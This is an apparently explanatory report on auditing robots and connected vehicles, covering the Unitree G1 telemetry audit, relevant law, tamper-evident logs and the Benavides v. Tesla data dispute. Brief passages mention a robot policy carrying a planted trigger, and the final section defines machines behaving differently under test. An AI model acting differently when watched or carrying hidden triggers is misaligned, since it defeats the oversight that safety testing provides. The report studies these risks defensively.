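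Norway's transport ministry responded on 4 May 2026 by telling the public roads administration to find out what data buses send and receive, whether they can run without a network connection over time, and whether physical tests are needed (*Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026). The results are due by 1 February 2027.

The ministry then published a consultation paper on 19 August, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). The ministry acknowledged that the weaknesses could affect all modern buses, whatever their country of origin or type of engine. Its main concern was dependence on a few suppliers. It expected that, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses would by 2033 come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. It proposed guidance for buyers and a security exemption from the rule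 that new city buses must have zero emissions, but it did not propose a ban. The consultation closed on 19 November.

Denmark's result was more reassuring but based on weaker evidence. According to EconoTimes, the Danish transport company Movia released an assessment by the consultancy EY in September 2026 and concluded that it had no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong scored 100% for software updates, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and didn't test any buses, so the score measures how well Yutong's paperwork matched the requirements. It doesn't contradict Ruter's findings, because a maker can document its update system perfectly and still be able to stop a bus with it.

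### The policy as a file

When a robot runs its policy on board, an auditor who can access the weights file can copy it and calculate its hash. If two robots' weights files have the same hash, the weights are almost certainly identical. Comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether a reviewer's robot has the same policy as one from a shop, or whether an update left the policy unchanged.

Different hashes are less informative than matching ones. A maker might have rounded the policy's weights to save memory, which can leave the robot's behaviour almost unchanged, or retrained the policy to ignore people on the floor. If each robot encrypts its weights with its own key, even identical policies will have different hashes.

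The file may also describe the neural network's structure, from which an auditor can sometimes work out how many camera images the policy takes in and how many joint targets it produces. The structure could also show that the policy has no input for sound, although another program on the robot might still use the microphones.

None of this lets an auditor read the policy directly, because the file contains no written rules. If a policy has learned to stay a metre away from people, that distance results from millions of multiplications and may vary with the lighting or a person's clothing.

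The policy's weights don't determine the robot's movement on their own. Ordinary code prepares the camera images and converts the policy's output into joint angles. If an update doubled the conversion factor, the robot would move differently even though the hash of the weights stayed the same. Auditors can read this code, so they should examine it even when the policy is opaque.

### The law on access

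Decrypting firmware can be illegal, even for someone who owns the robot. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current set runs from 28 October 2024 to October 2027.

One exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make such devices or their users safer. The exemption would plausibly cover work like the Go1 analysis.

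The exemption doesn't protect researchers from other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Owning a robot doesn't give anyone permission to break into its maker's cloud. The exemption also doesn't allow people to distribute tools for breaking the locks. It covers only security research, so if a robot uploads video exactly as its maker intended, the maker could argue that there is no flaw to investigate. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for studying bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI.

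Copyright also makes other people's work difficult to check. Helmke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mens Sana In Corpore Sano* that copyright makes it harder for researchers to share firmware collections. A second auditor may therefore have to find the same image again, and the maker may have removed it.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products sold in the EU to document the products' cybersecurity risks and draw up an SBOM that covers at least the main components. A cloud service counts as part of the product if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, but makers don't have to publish the SBOM, so an owner may still have to reconstruct it with tools like RelicBOM. The act excludes vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval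 rules, including city buses.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and they also cover products already on the market. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and it must also inform affected users.

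A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Two researchers' demonstration of a tunnel on their own robot dog doesn't meet that definition, so a maker in Unitree's position would have to report the flaw under this rule only if there were also reliable evidence of malicious use.

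## The Unitree G1 audit and what its evidence supports

An auditor who has both a robot's firmware and a recording of its traffic can compare what the robot is able to send with what it does send. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) makes this comparison for the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with a depth camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and microphones. The paper is the fullest public example of such an audit.

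Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security. In the report he recommends protecting humanoids with AI security agents, which his company develops, so he has a commercial interest in alarming findings.

### Opening the robot and reading its messages

The Alias Robotics team opened the G1's chest and identified the parts on its main circuit board, including an eight-core processor, a storage chip and a wireless module. They copied the robot's complete file system and worked out how its programs fit together. A central program starts the robot's other services and restarts any that stop. The team mapped 22 of the services it manages. Unitree had left thousands of function names in the central program, which makes machine code much easier to follow.

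Two layers of encryption protected the robot's main settings files. The team broke the outer layer, but the inner one withstood more than 500 attempts. Mayoral-Vilches gave the robot's security a B+ and called its design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. Some of his judgements were less careful. When comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, he credited it with having no hardcoded secrets, although his team had just recovered an encryption key that every G1 shares.

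The team then watched the robot's network connections while it ran. Within five seconds of starting up, the G1 opened lasting connections to two of its maker's servers, one from a program that reports the robot's condition and one from the program that handles updates. A third connection belonged to the robot's chat service.

TLS encrypted the first two connections, so the team installed a probe inside the robot. A program passes each readable message to an encryption function before sending it. The probe copied this function's input, which let the team read the messages without breaking the encryption.

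The key evidence therefore required control of the robot's operating system. Mayoral-Vilches used his company's own robot and withheld how he gained access because others could misuse the method. Withholding it was responsible, but a second team has to find its own way in before it can check the result.

### Status messages

On 9 September 2025, the probe captured a message from the robot to the main server. The message listed the voltage of each battery cell and the battery's temperature and charge (44%). It also listed the robot's orientation (pitch, roll and yaw), the position and temperature of its joint motors, the running programs, and how much of the processor and memory they were using.

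Each such message was about 4.5 kilobytes, and the robot's software was set to send one every 300 seconds. At that rate, a robot left on all day would send 288 messages, or about 1.3 megabytes.

A single captured message establishes that this G1 sent this kind of data. It is also good evidence that other G1s with the same software did so, because the reporting program and its timer were in the installed firmware.

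Status data can be sensitive. CIIRC points out that motor and orientation readings collected over a long period can reveal how people use a robot and, indirectly, the layout of the rooms it works in. One reading every five minutes could show when a laboratory is busy, though it can't trace the path of an arm. Reports that infrequent don't support Mayoral-Vilches's stronger suggestion that remote operators had "near-instantaneous awareness" of the robot and its surroundings, and the captured message did not describe the surroundings.

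### Cameras, microphones and the streaming library

The team found more than 40 active data streams inside the G1. The streams carried microphone audio, video from the depth camera at up to 1920 by 1080 pixels and 15 frames a second, lidar maps, and the robot's position.

Most of this is unsurprising. A robot that avoids furniture has to pass lidar data to the program that plans its steps, and one that answers questions has to pass sound to the program that recognises speech. An internal stream shows that the data exist in a form other programs can use, but not that any program sends them out of the building.

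An Amazon software library is stronger evidence because it is made for streaming video to the cloud. It shows that the G1 had at least part of what it needed to stream its camera feed. But a maker might include such a library so that owners can watch through an app, and the team did not report seeing the G1 use it to send video to Unitree.

From these findings, Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the G1 is a "trojan horse" suited to espionage. He describes hypothetical scenarios in which robots record confidential meetings in factories, map secure corridors in government buildings and overhear patients in hospitals, but he offers no recorded case of a G1 doing any of this. The scenarios are still useful to a hospital deciding where to let a G1 walk, since the robot has the sensors to carry them out.

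### How much data left the robot

The report also gives the amount of data the robot sent to each server during a ten-minute capture. Dividing the bytes by the time gives the average rate. For the main server:

187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits a second

This is 2.5 kilobits a second, but Mayoral-Vilches also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the same connection, about 400 times higher. The figures for the second server differ by an even larger factor.

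| | Main server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent in ten minutes | 187,378 | 27,301 |
| Average rate calculated from those bytes | 2.5 kbit/s | 0.36 kbit/s |
| Rate stated in the report | 1.03 Mbit/s | 0.39 Mbit/s |
| Data the stated rate would produce in ten minutes | 77 MB | 29 MB |

The higher numbers are plausibly momentary speeds, though this is only an inference from the figures. Mayoral-Vilches calls them "delivery rates", and Linux displays a figure of that name for each connection, estimating how fast recent packets got through. At 1.03 megabits a second, a 4.5-kilobyte status message takes about 35 milliseconds to send, and the connection can then carry nothing for minutes, so a momentary speed doesn't show how much data is sent over time.

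If the byte counts are right, the G1 was not sending continuous video to the main server during those ten minutes. At 15 frames a second, the camera would have produced 9,000 frames, leaving about 21 bytes for each. A complete picture at full resolution can easily take 100 kilobytes. Even a poor-quality stream of 300 kilobits a second would have needed 22.5 megabytes, 120 times what the robot sent.

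The same 187,378 bytes could hold about five seconds of that poor-quality video, or a small still picture every minute. A transcript of ten minutes' conversation would take up about nine kilobytes, so volume alone can't rule out a transcript. The probe is better evidence here than the byte count, and everything Mayoral-Vilches lists from its readings is status data.

At one every 300 seconds, two or three status messages would account for only 9 to 14 of the 187 kilobytes transferred in ten minutes. To fill the total, the robot would have had to send about 41 messages, or one every 15 seconds. It may have reported that often, or the connection may have carried something else.

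Alternatively, the counter may have been running since the connection opened. In that case, 41 messages at five-minute intervals would mean the robot had been connected for nearly three and a half hours, which is plausible for a robot on a test stand. This too is an inference, but it would make the true ten-minute total smaller, so it wouldn't weaken the argument against continuous video.

That argument applies only to the connection the team measured. Mayoral-Vilches gives no byte count for the chat connection, which seems the most likely to carry speech. A video-streaming library would also normally open its own connection, so a low byte count on the telemetry link is weak evidence about video streaming. The capture lasted ten minutes, or 0.7% of a day, so it would almost certainly have missed an upload that happened once a day.

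An auditor could have used a byte count from the router alone to argue that the robot was not streaming video continuously. Showing what the robot did send required the probe.

### "Unequivocal" and unconfirmed

Mayoral-Vilches calls the evidence "unequivocal" in a sentence that makes three claims: these robots continuously send out detailed operational data, they are capable of audio and video surveillance, and they transmit "this information" abroad without the user's knowledge or consent. The capture supports the first claim, if "continuously" can mean every few minutes, and the firmware supports the second. The third is a problem because readers can easily take "this information" to include sound and video. His abstract explicitly lists audio, visual and spatial data among what the robot transmits, but the captured message does not show this.

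A shorter companion paper on the same robot is more cautious. In its third version, the researchers write of the audio, video and spatial channels that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". That is the accurate account of the evidence, and the most important sentence in either paper for a buyer.

News reports differed in the same way. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) described telemetry that "could potentially include" audio, visual and spatial data. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reported that captured samples showed the robot sending sound from its microphones and video from its cameras. The published sample contains neither. The article presented a capability as a recorded event, and readers could discover this only by checking the original message.

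The team saw status data in their limited observations of the G1. What else the robot sends is unknown, so these findings don't rule out that it transmits video.

### What Unitree replied

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025, six months after the Go1 tunnel became public. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said its robots are designed for offline use and connect to the internet only if the customer sets up and authorises the connection. It said a connected robot may send "basic product information", such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. Unitree also said that it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation, and that it had fixed most of the security problems users had found.

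Both sides therefore agree that a connected G1 sends status data to its maker, although joint positions and a list of running programs are more than most people would call "basic product information". They disagree about consent, where the servers are and, at least in the report's stronger passages, whether the data include anything private.

Both accounts of consent could be true. An owner might connect a G1 to Wi-Fi to get software updates, which Unitree could call authorisation, without learning that the robot reports its condition every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches found no privacy policy, no request for consent and no way to opt out, and he concludes that the robot breaches European data protection law. That law covers personal data, so battery voltages alone would be a weak basis for his conclusion. It depends partly on whether Unitree can link a robot's messages to a person, for instance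 through a serial number attached to a customer's account.

The servers' location is uncertain. Mayoral-Vilches places them in China. The settings his team found list one server for China and a default server labelled "global", which fits Unitree's description of regional servers. But the label doesn't show where the default server is, and a server in Singapore could still pass the data on.

### A single firm's result

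The evidence still comes from one firm. CIIRC, writing after both papers had appeared, notes that public evidence about the G1's data transmission rests mainly on these two studies and that nobody has replicated them at scale across firmware versions. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises reporting by Tech Times, likewise found that a year later no independent audit of the whole robot had resolved the dispute. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported that other researchers had disclosed further ways to take control of a G1, one of them over Bluetooth. These disclosures don't show what the robot sends to Unitree.

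Existing techniques would be enough for a useful replication. A second team could put the same kind of probe in a G1 with a stated firmware version and count the bytes on every connection, including the chat service, for weeks. It could then compare days when people talked to the robot with days when they didn't. Unitree's account would be much more credible if the chat connection carried speech only after someone had asked the robot a question. If it carried speech all day, the "trojan horse" description would seem less of an exaggeration.

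TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026) lists perception and interaction among the areas improved. Both involve the sensors at issue, so findings from a G1 in September 2025 are a reason to test the G1+ but can't replace that testing.

The audit also does not compare Unitree with its competitors. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A G1 costs about $13,500, according to Humanoid.guide, and 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Humanoids that another company leases to a few car factories may send much more data to their manufacturer, but no outsider has had the chance to check.

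### The FCC's decision

The US government restricted this kind of robot without waiting for a second audit. On 28 July 2026, the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation to be imported or sold in the US, and new equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC acted on a determination by security officials from several agencies, convened by the White House, because it can't add products on its own initiative.

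Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the definition of advanced robotic devices, which covers machines that move along the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, sense their surroundings, and run control software on board or remotely. Humanoids and robot dogs qualify, and many robot vacuums and lawnmowers may too, but fixed factory arms do not.

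A robot must also have a network connection capable of at least 200 kilobits a second. The G1's main telemetry connection averaged about 2.5 kilobits a second in the Alias Robotics capture, but the rule concerns the hardware's capacity, so that average doesn't mean the G1 fails it.

Whether a robot counts as foreign depends on where and how it is made, not on the maker's nationality, so the FCC listing also affects American companies that build their robots abroad. To count as domestic, a product generally has to be manufactured in the US, with American components making up more than 65% of the cost of its parts, although the rules are looser for goods sold off the shelf. The listing contains no finding against any individual manufacturer, so Humanoid.guide's statement that the FCC had listed Unitree itself is wrong.

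Models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale, and people can keep the robots they have. A waiver also lets those models receive certain software updates, including security patches, until at least 1 January 2029. Unitree told investors that its existing major products remained authorised but that future models might be shut out, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

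There is a reasonable case for this decision. The officials feared that foreign intelligence services could use robots to watch Americans, or that someone could take control of the robots remotely. Both fears concern what a maker or an attacker might do later, perhaps in a crisis. A month of clean recordings is weak evidence of that, especially since the next update can change the software. Testing every version of every model would take many engineers. The officials also worried about depending on foreign suppliers, a risk that traffic recordings can't measure. A rule about production applies to every new model at once, and a maker can't pass it by behaving well during a test.

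The first argument against the rule is that it poorly targets the surveillance it is supposed to prevent. It would not affect an American-made humanoid that streamed video of its owner's kitchen to a server all day, but it could bar a foreign robot with no camera if that robot sensed its surroundings in some other way. The G1, whose telemetry prompted much of the public concern, can stay on the market if its model is already authorised.

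Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reported that Beijing quickly accused the US of protectionism. The terms for exemptions lend that complaint some support, because a maker seeking "conditional approval" from the Department of War, the US defence department, has to submit a detailed plan for moving production to the US. That requirement addresses dependence on foreign suppliers but doesn't show where a robot sends its data.

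Chinese analysts quoted by Ma also expect the restrictions to slow American robotics research. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is somewhat plausible because many of Unitree's humanoids go to researchers. The effect should be modest while laboratories can still buy the authorised models, and should grow as those models become outdated.

Where a robot is produced is a defensible test for supply risk but a poor one for surveillance. The approval process leaves room for testing the two separately. Applicants already have to disclose who supplies their software updates and where their firmware comes from. The Department of War may ask for more, such as the firmware itself and recordings of what the robot sends on every connection over a period much longer than ten minutes.

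## What actuator logs and data recorders can prove

Unitree's G1 humanoid sends its maker a set of joint positions every few minutes. A gripper can break a glass in a fifth of a second, so an investigator needs a far more detailed record to find out how it happened. The software that moves a joint has to read the joint's position many times a second, but the robot may not save those readings.

### What a robot records, and for how long

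Besides motor commands and measurements, an actuator log can contain mode changes, such as a switch from autonomous operation to remote control, and an operator's inputs. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes also recording camera images, microphone audio and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI.

These records come from different parts of the machine. A joint's controller may store only a fault code, while the robot's main computer can save the messages that pass between programs, which ROS 2 has a built-in tool for. The maker's cloud may receive only a summary. Surve and colleagues recommend recording what crosses each interface between a robot's layers for later audits.

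Storage limits how much data a robot can keep. A hypothetical humanoid with 30 joints that saves four numbers per joint, at four bytes each, would record 480 bytes per set of readings. At 1,000 sets a second, the rate at which Figure's Helix 02 sends motor commands, its log would grow by about 41 gigabytes a day, excluding video. At 50 sets a second, it would grow by about 2 gigabytes a day.

Makers therefore have good reasons to record less often, or to keep only the minutes around a fault. But a log with 50 entries a second has 20 milliseconds between entries, so a 5-millisecond spike in a motor's current has only a one-in-four chance of appearing in it.

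### A gripper that closed too hard

Suppose a robot is meant to hold a wine glass with a force of 8 newtons, and the glass breaks when the robot picks it up. A good log would record four figures at that moment: the force the policy specified, the force in the command that reached the motor, the force calculated from the motor's current, and the reading from a separate fingertip sensor. Comparing them shows where to look for the fault.

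| Policy's request | Command to the motor | Force calculated from current | Fingertip reading | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 N | 40 N | 40 N | 40 N | The request |
| 8 N | 40 N | 40 N | 40 N | Software between the policy and the motor |
| 8 N | 8 N | 40 N | 40 N | The motor or its controller |
| 8 N | 8 N | 8 N | 40 N | The current sensor or its calibration |
| 8 N | 8 N | 8 N | 8 N | Possibly the glass |

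Without the fingertip sensor, the last two rows would look the same. The comparison is also harder with grippers that take position commands instead of force commands. If software tells such a gripper to close to 60 millimetres around a glass 65 millimetres wide, it will keep squeezing until it reaches its motor's current limit. The command looks harmless unless the investigator knows the width of the glass.

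The request in the first row might have come from a remote operator rather than the policy, so the investigator also needs the entries for mode and operator input. Car crash investigators often face the same question. In one Texas crash, a Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, by fully pressing the accelerator. From the car's speed alone, an investigator would have had trouble telling whether the driver or the software was responsible.

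If the policy did command 40 newtons, the actuator log can't show why, because it records only the result of the policy's calculation. The policy may have misclassified the glass as a steel cup, it may have been trained only on sturdy cups, or someone may have planted a trigger that makes it squeeze. A saved camera image can help by showing whether the glass was clearly visible.

### Protecting a log from later edits

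A log is essentially the maker's own account of what its robot did. The maker decides which events its software records and may be the only one able to decode the file. The account may well be accurate, but an investigator has reason to check it against other evidence when the maker could be liable for the accident.

One published remedy is a hash chain, which uses the same construction as the security-chip register in attestation:

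hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ)

Here eₖ is the k-th log entry, hₖ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 500 from 40 newtons to 8, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

Whoever controls the log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 500 onwards. To prevent that, the robot has to regularly send its latest hash to somebody else, such as the owner or an insurer. If it does so once a minute, an edit to any entry more than a minute old will conflict with a hash that the editor can't change. The recipient learns nothing about the robot's movements from the hash.

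In 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a logging design for machines that can't report often. The logging program protects each entry with a secret key, then calculates the next key from it and deletes the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon can't forge the morning's entries, because the program has already deleted their keys. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first key and can check the whole log. For a robot, that computer would have to belong to someone other than the maker, since anyone with the first key can forge a convincing log.

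All of these methods protect entries only after the robot has written them. If the software never records grip force, or stops recording whenever a remote operator connects, the chain will still be intact. Attestation can help by showing that the robot loaded the expected logging program, which an auditor may have examined for such gaps. However, that program can still record incorrect data. Surve and colleagues cite research on industrial robot controllers in which tampering with firmware and parameters undermined basic safety properties. A joint controller with altered calibration could send false positions to an unmodified logging program.

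### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should have an equivalent, which they called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

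The recorder can be a separate device or a program in the robot's controller. Data flow only into it, so it can't affect the robot's operation. It stores the time from both its own clock and the robot's, which helps an investigator put events in order if the clocks differ.

The draft has fields for each actuator's demanded and actual values, which is enough for part of the gripper comparison. It has no dedicated field for motor current or for whether a remote operator is in control, though makers can define extra fields. All the sensor and motor fields are optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time and a checksum, a short number calculated from each record.

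That checksum can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic one that an editor could recalculate. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. With room for a million records and 1,000 new ones a second, it would hold less than 17 minutes of data, so leaving the robot running for longer than that after an accident could erase the records of it.

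Another optional field holds a code for the robot's decision and the reason for it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that works through explicit rules, because the recorder can store the rule that applied, but a vision-language-action model has no such rule. If another program writes an explanation of the model's decision, the investigator has to check whether the explanation is true. The paper does not settle which data to record, how often and over what period, or how to keep them private.

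Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, has tried the recorder in staged accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer wearing a robotic upper-body frame acted out an accident. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. This is a sensible way to find out whether investigators can use a log, but a weak test of whether the log would withstand tampering by a maker with something to hide, because nobody in the exercise had a reason to alter it.

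A separate recorder also depends on the robot for its data. If the controller sends a reading of 8 newtons when the true force is 40, the recorder will securely store the wrong reading.

### Measuring from outside

An investigator can avoid that problem with instruments the maker doesn't control. A video camera recording 60 frames a second can show to within 17 milliseconds when the fingers closed and the glass broke, but not how hard the fingers squeezed. Motion capture, in which several cameras track reflective markers, measures an arm's position far more precisely, but it usually needs a prepared room.

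Sound can reveal a straining motor, and the investigator can use the sudden crack of the glass to line up the video with the log. In 2017, Christian Bayens and colleagues used sound and the movement of the print head to detect tampering with 3D printers. A printer repeats the same job precisely, so a recording of a good print is a useful reference. The comparison would be harder for a home robot, which picks up different objects from different places.

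Power draw is closer to what the investigator wants to know, because a motor that grips harder uses more current. But a meter on a robot's battery measures the power used by the whole body. If the gripper draws an extra 48 watts for a fifth of a second, a meter that reports one average per second will show an increase of less than 10 watts. Changes in the power used by a humanoid's legs could easily hide that increase.

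None of these instruments can show which command the motor received, so they can't distinguish between the cases in the first three rows of the gripper table. They can contradict a false log, and they can reveal a movement that the log omits, which no hash chain can do. But someone has to be recording at the time, and few people film their kitchen all day.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The car in *Benavides v. Tesla* had made a detailed record, and the dispute over the data was about access to it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

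After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of data from its computer. Tesla can use it to make a video annotated with what the car detected and where it planned to drive. Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcripts, reported that this car's snapshot reached Tesla within about three minutes and included video and messages sent over the car's internal wiring.

According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had found forward-camera footage and some diagnostic logs but had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had sent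 it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted the data had been on its servers all along.

A hacker known online as greentheonly found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The car had marked the snapshot for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receiving it, but the data were still there. Tesla had proposed switching the computer on to see what it contained. The hacker strongly objected, and a forensic engineer for the plaintiffs testified that starting the computer would launch automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk.

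The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately withholding the data and trying to destroy it. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that the evidence didn't show it had acted deliberately. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analyzing the snapshot. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. The deletion could have been a cover-up or a routine clearing of storage.

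At the trial, the jury watched an annotated video made from the snapshot. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. They agreed on what the car had detected, so both could use the recording to argue about who should have acted on it.

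In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts Tesla's share at about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) links the punitive damages to suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant when it asked for a new trial.

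In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did four business groups. The business groups' brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), argues that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by accelerating and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The appeal is mainly about product liability and the size of the damages, so the ruling may barely address access to data.

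The case is encouraging for outside auditors because an expert recovered, without Tesla's help, a record that Tesla said it didn't have. But he succeeded because the police had kept the computers for five years and the plaintiffs could get them through the lawsuit. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened its controls.

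A recording of the car's mobile traffic might also have helped. Philip Koopman, an engineer with no direct knowledge of the case, said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla "phones home after the crash" with some of its operating data. Even if the upload was encrypted, its size and timing would have been a good reason to doubt that Tesla had received nothing.

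### Recorders in cars

Many cars also have an event data recorder, which saves a few basic measurements when a sudden change of speed suggests a collision. Federal investigators used data from a Tesla's recorder after a 2021 crash that killed two people in the car. The crash led to another Florida lawsuit in which a judge sanctioned Tesla for failing to share evidence as required, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025).

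US rules don't require cars to have a data recorder, but they set the minimum data that one must record, including speed and brake use. The long-standing minimum covers the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. A December 2024 rule raises this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second for future cars. Carmakers must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, and a 2015 law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. An owner can therefore retrieve the data without relying on the carmaker.

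The EU has required data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. Its law focuses on giving anonymised data to national authorities for accident research.

The jolt of a collision triggers a car's data recorder, so the recorder can miss accidents that barely slow the car, such as some collisions with pedestrians. A recorder that works the same way in a humanoid might save data when the robot falls down the stairs but not when it crushes someone's finger.

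UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated systems that can drive a car within a motorway lane. Cars with such a system must log when it switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. The log shows whether the system or the driver was in control, but it doesn't explain the system's decisions. The same log would be useful for a home robot that sometimes has a remote operator, but the regulation covers only road vehicles.

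The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers industrial robots, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires a log of interventions in a machine's safety software and of the versions installed, and the log must remain available for five years. Authorities can demand the log to check that the machine complies, but the regulation doesn't give the same right to a worker injured by the robot.

### The EU Data Act

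Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given people who own or rent a connected product a right to the data it generates. The company that holds the data, usually the maker, must provide it free, in a machine-readable format and at the same quality as the company's own copy. The user can also tell the company to send the data to somebody else, such as an outside auditor. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must give users direct access where this is relevant and technically feasible.

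The seller must also tell buyers before the sale what kinds of data the product can generate, roughly how much, and whether it stores the data on the device or on a server. An auditor could compare that description with the robot's network traffic.

The law is less helpful for the most detailed records. It covers data that the maker designed to be retrievable, so it may not cover motor readings that stay on the robot's internal wiring and disappear a millisecond later. It also doesn't require companies to keep everything their products measure. To protect trade secrets, companies can sometimes refuse a request, and users and companies can agree to restrict access that would endanger people by weakening the product's security. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt, and many robot start-ups are that small.

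A company that searches its servers badly, as Tesla did, can also reply in good faith that it has nothing to hand over. Only the user can demand the log under the Data Act. If the gripper crushes a visitor's hand, the visitor may need the owner's cooperation or a court order to get it.

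## Machines that behave differently under test

Investigators read a robot's log after something has gone wrong. Safety tests are meant to reveal the danger earlier, but they can do so only if the robot later behaves as it did in the laboratory. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that behaved differently on the road than in tests, and drivers used them for years before anyone found out.

### Explaining a mismatch

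Suppose a laboratory confirms that a home robot stays at least half a metre from people, and its owner later films it passing 20 centimetres from a child. The hallway may be too narrow for the robot to keep its distance. That would be ordinary variation, since the robot would do the same in a laboratory with a narrow hallway. A loose depth sensor would be a fault, which would probably affect only that robot and would still be present in a retest. The maker might also have openly tuned the robot for the laboratory's published test.

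Test-dependent behaviour means that a machine behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use, even when everything that ought to affect its behaviour is the same. Let y be the behaviour an auditor measures, and x the conditions that have a good engineering reason to affect it. The behaviour is test-dependent if the probabilities differ:

P(y | x, test) ≠ P(y | x, ordinary use)

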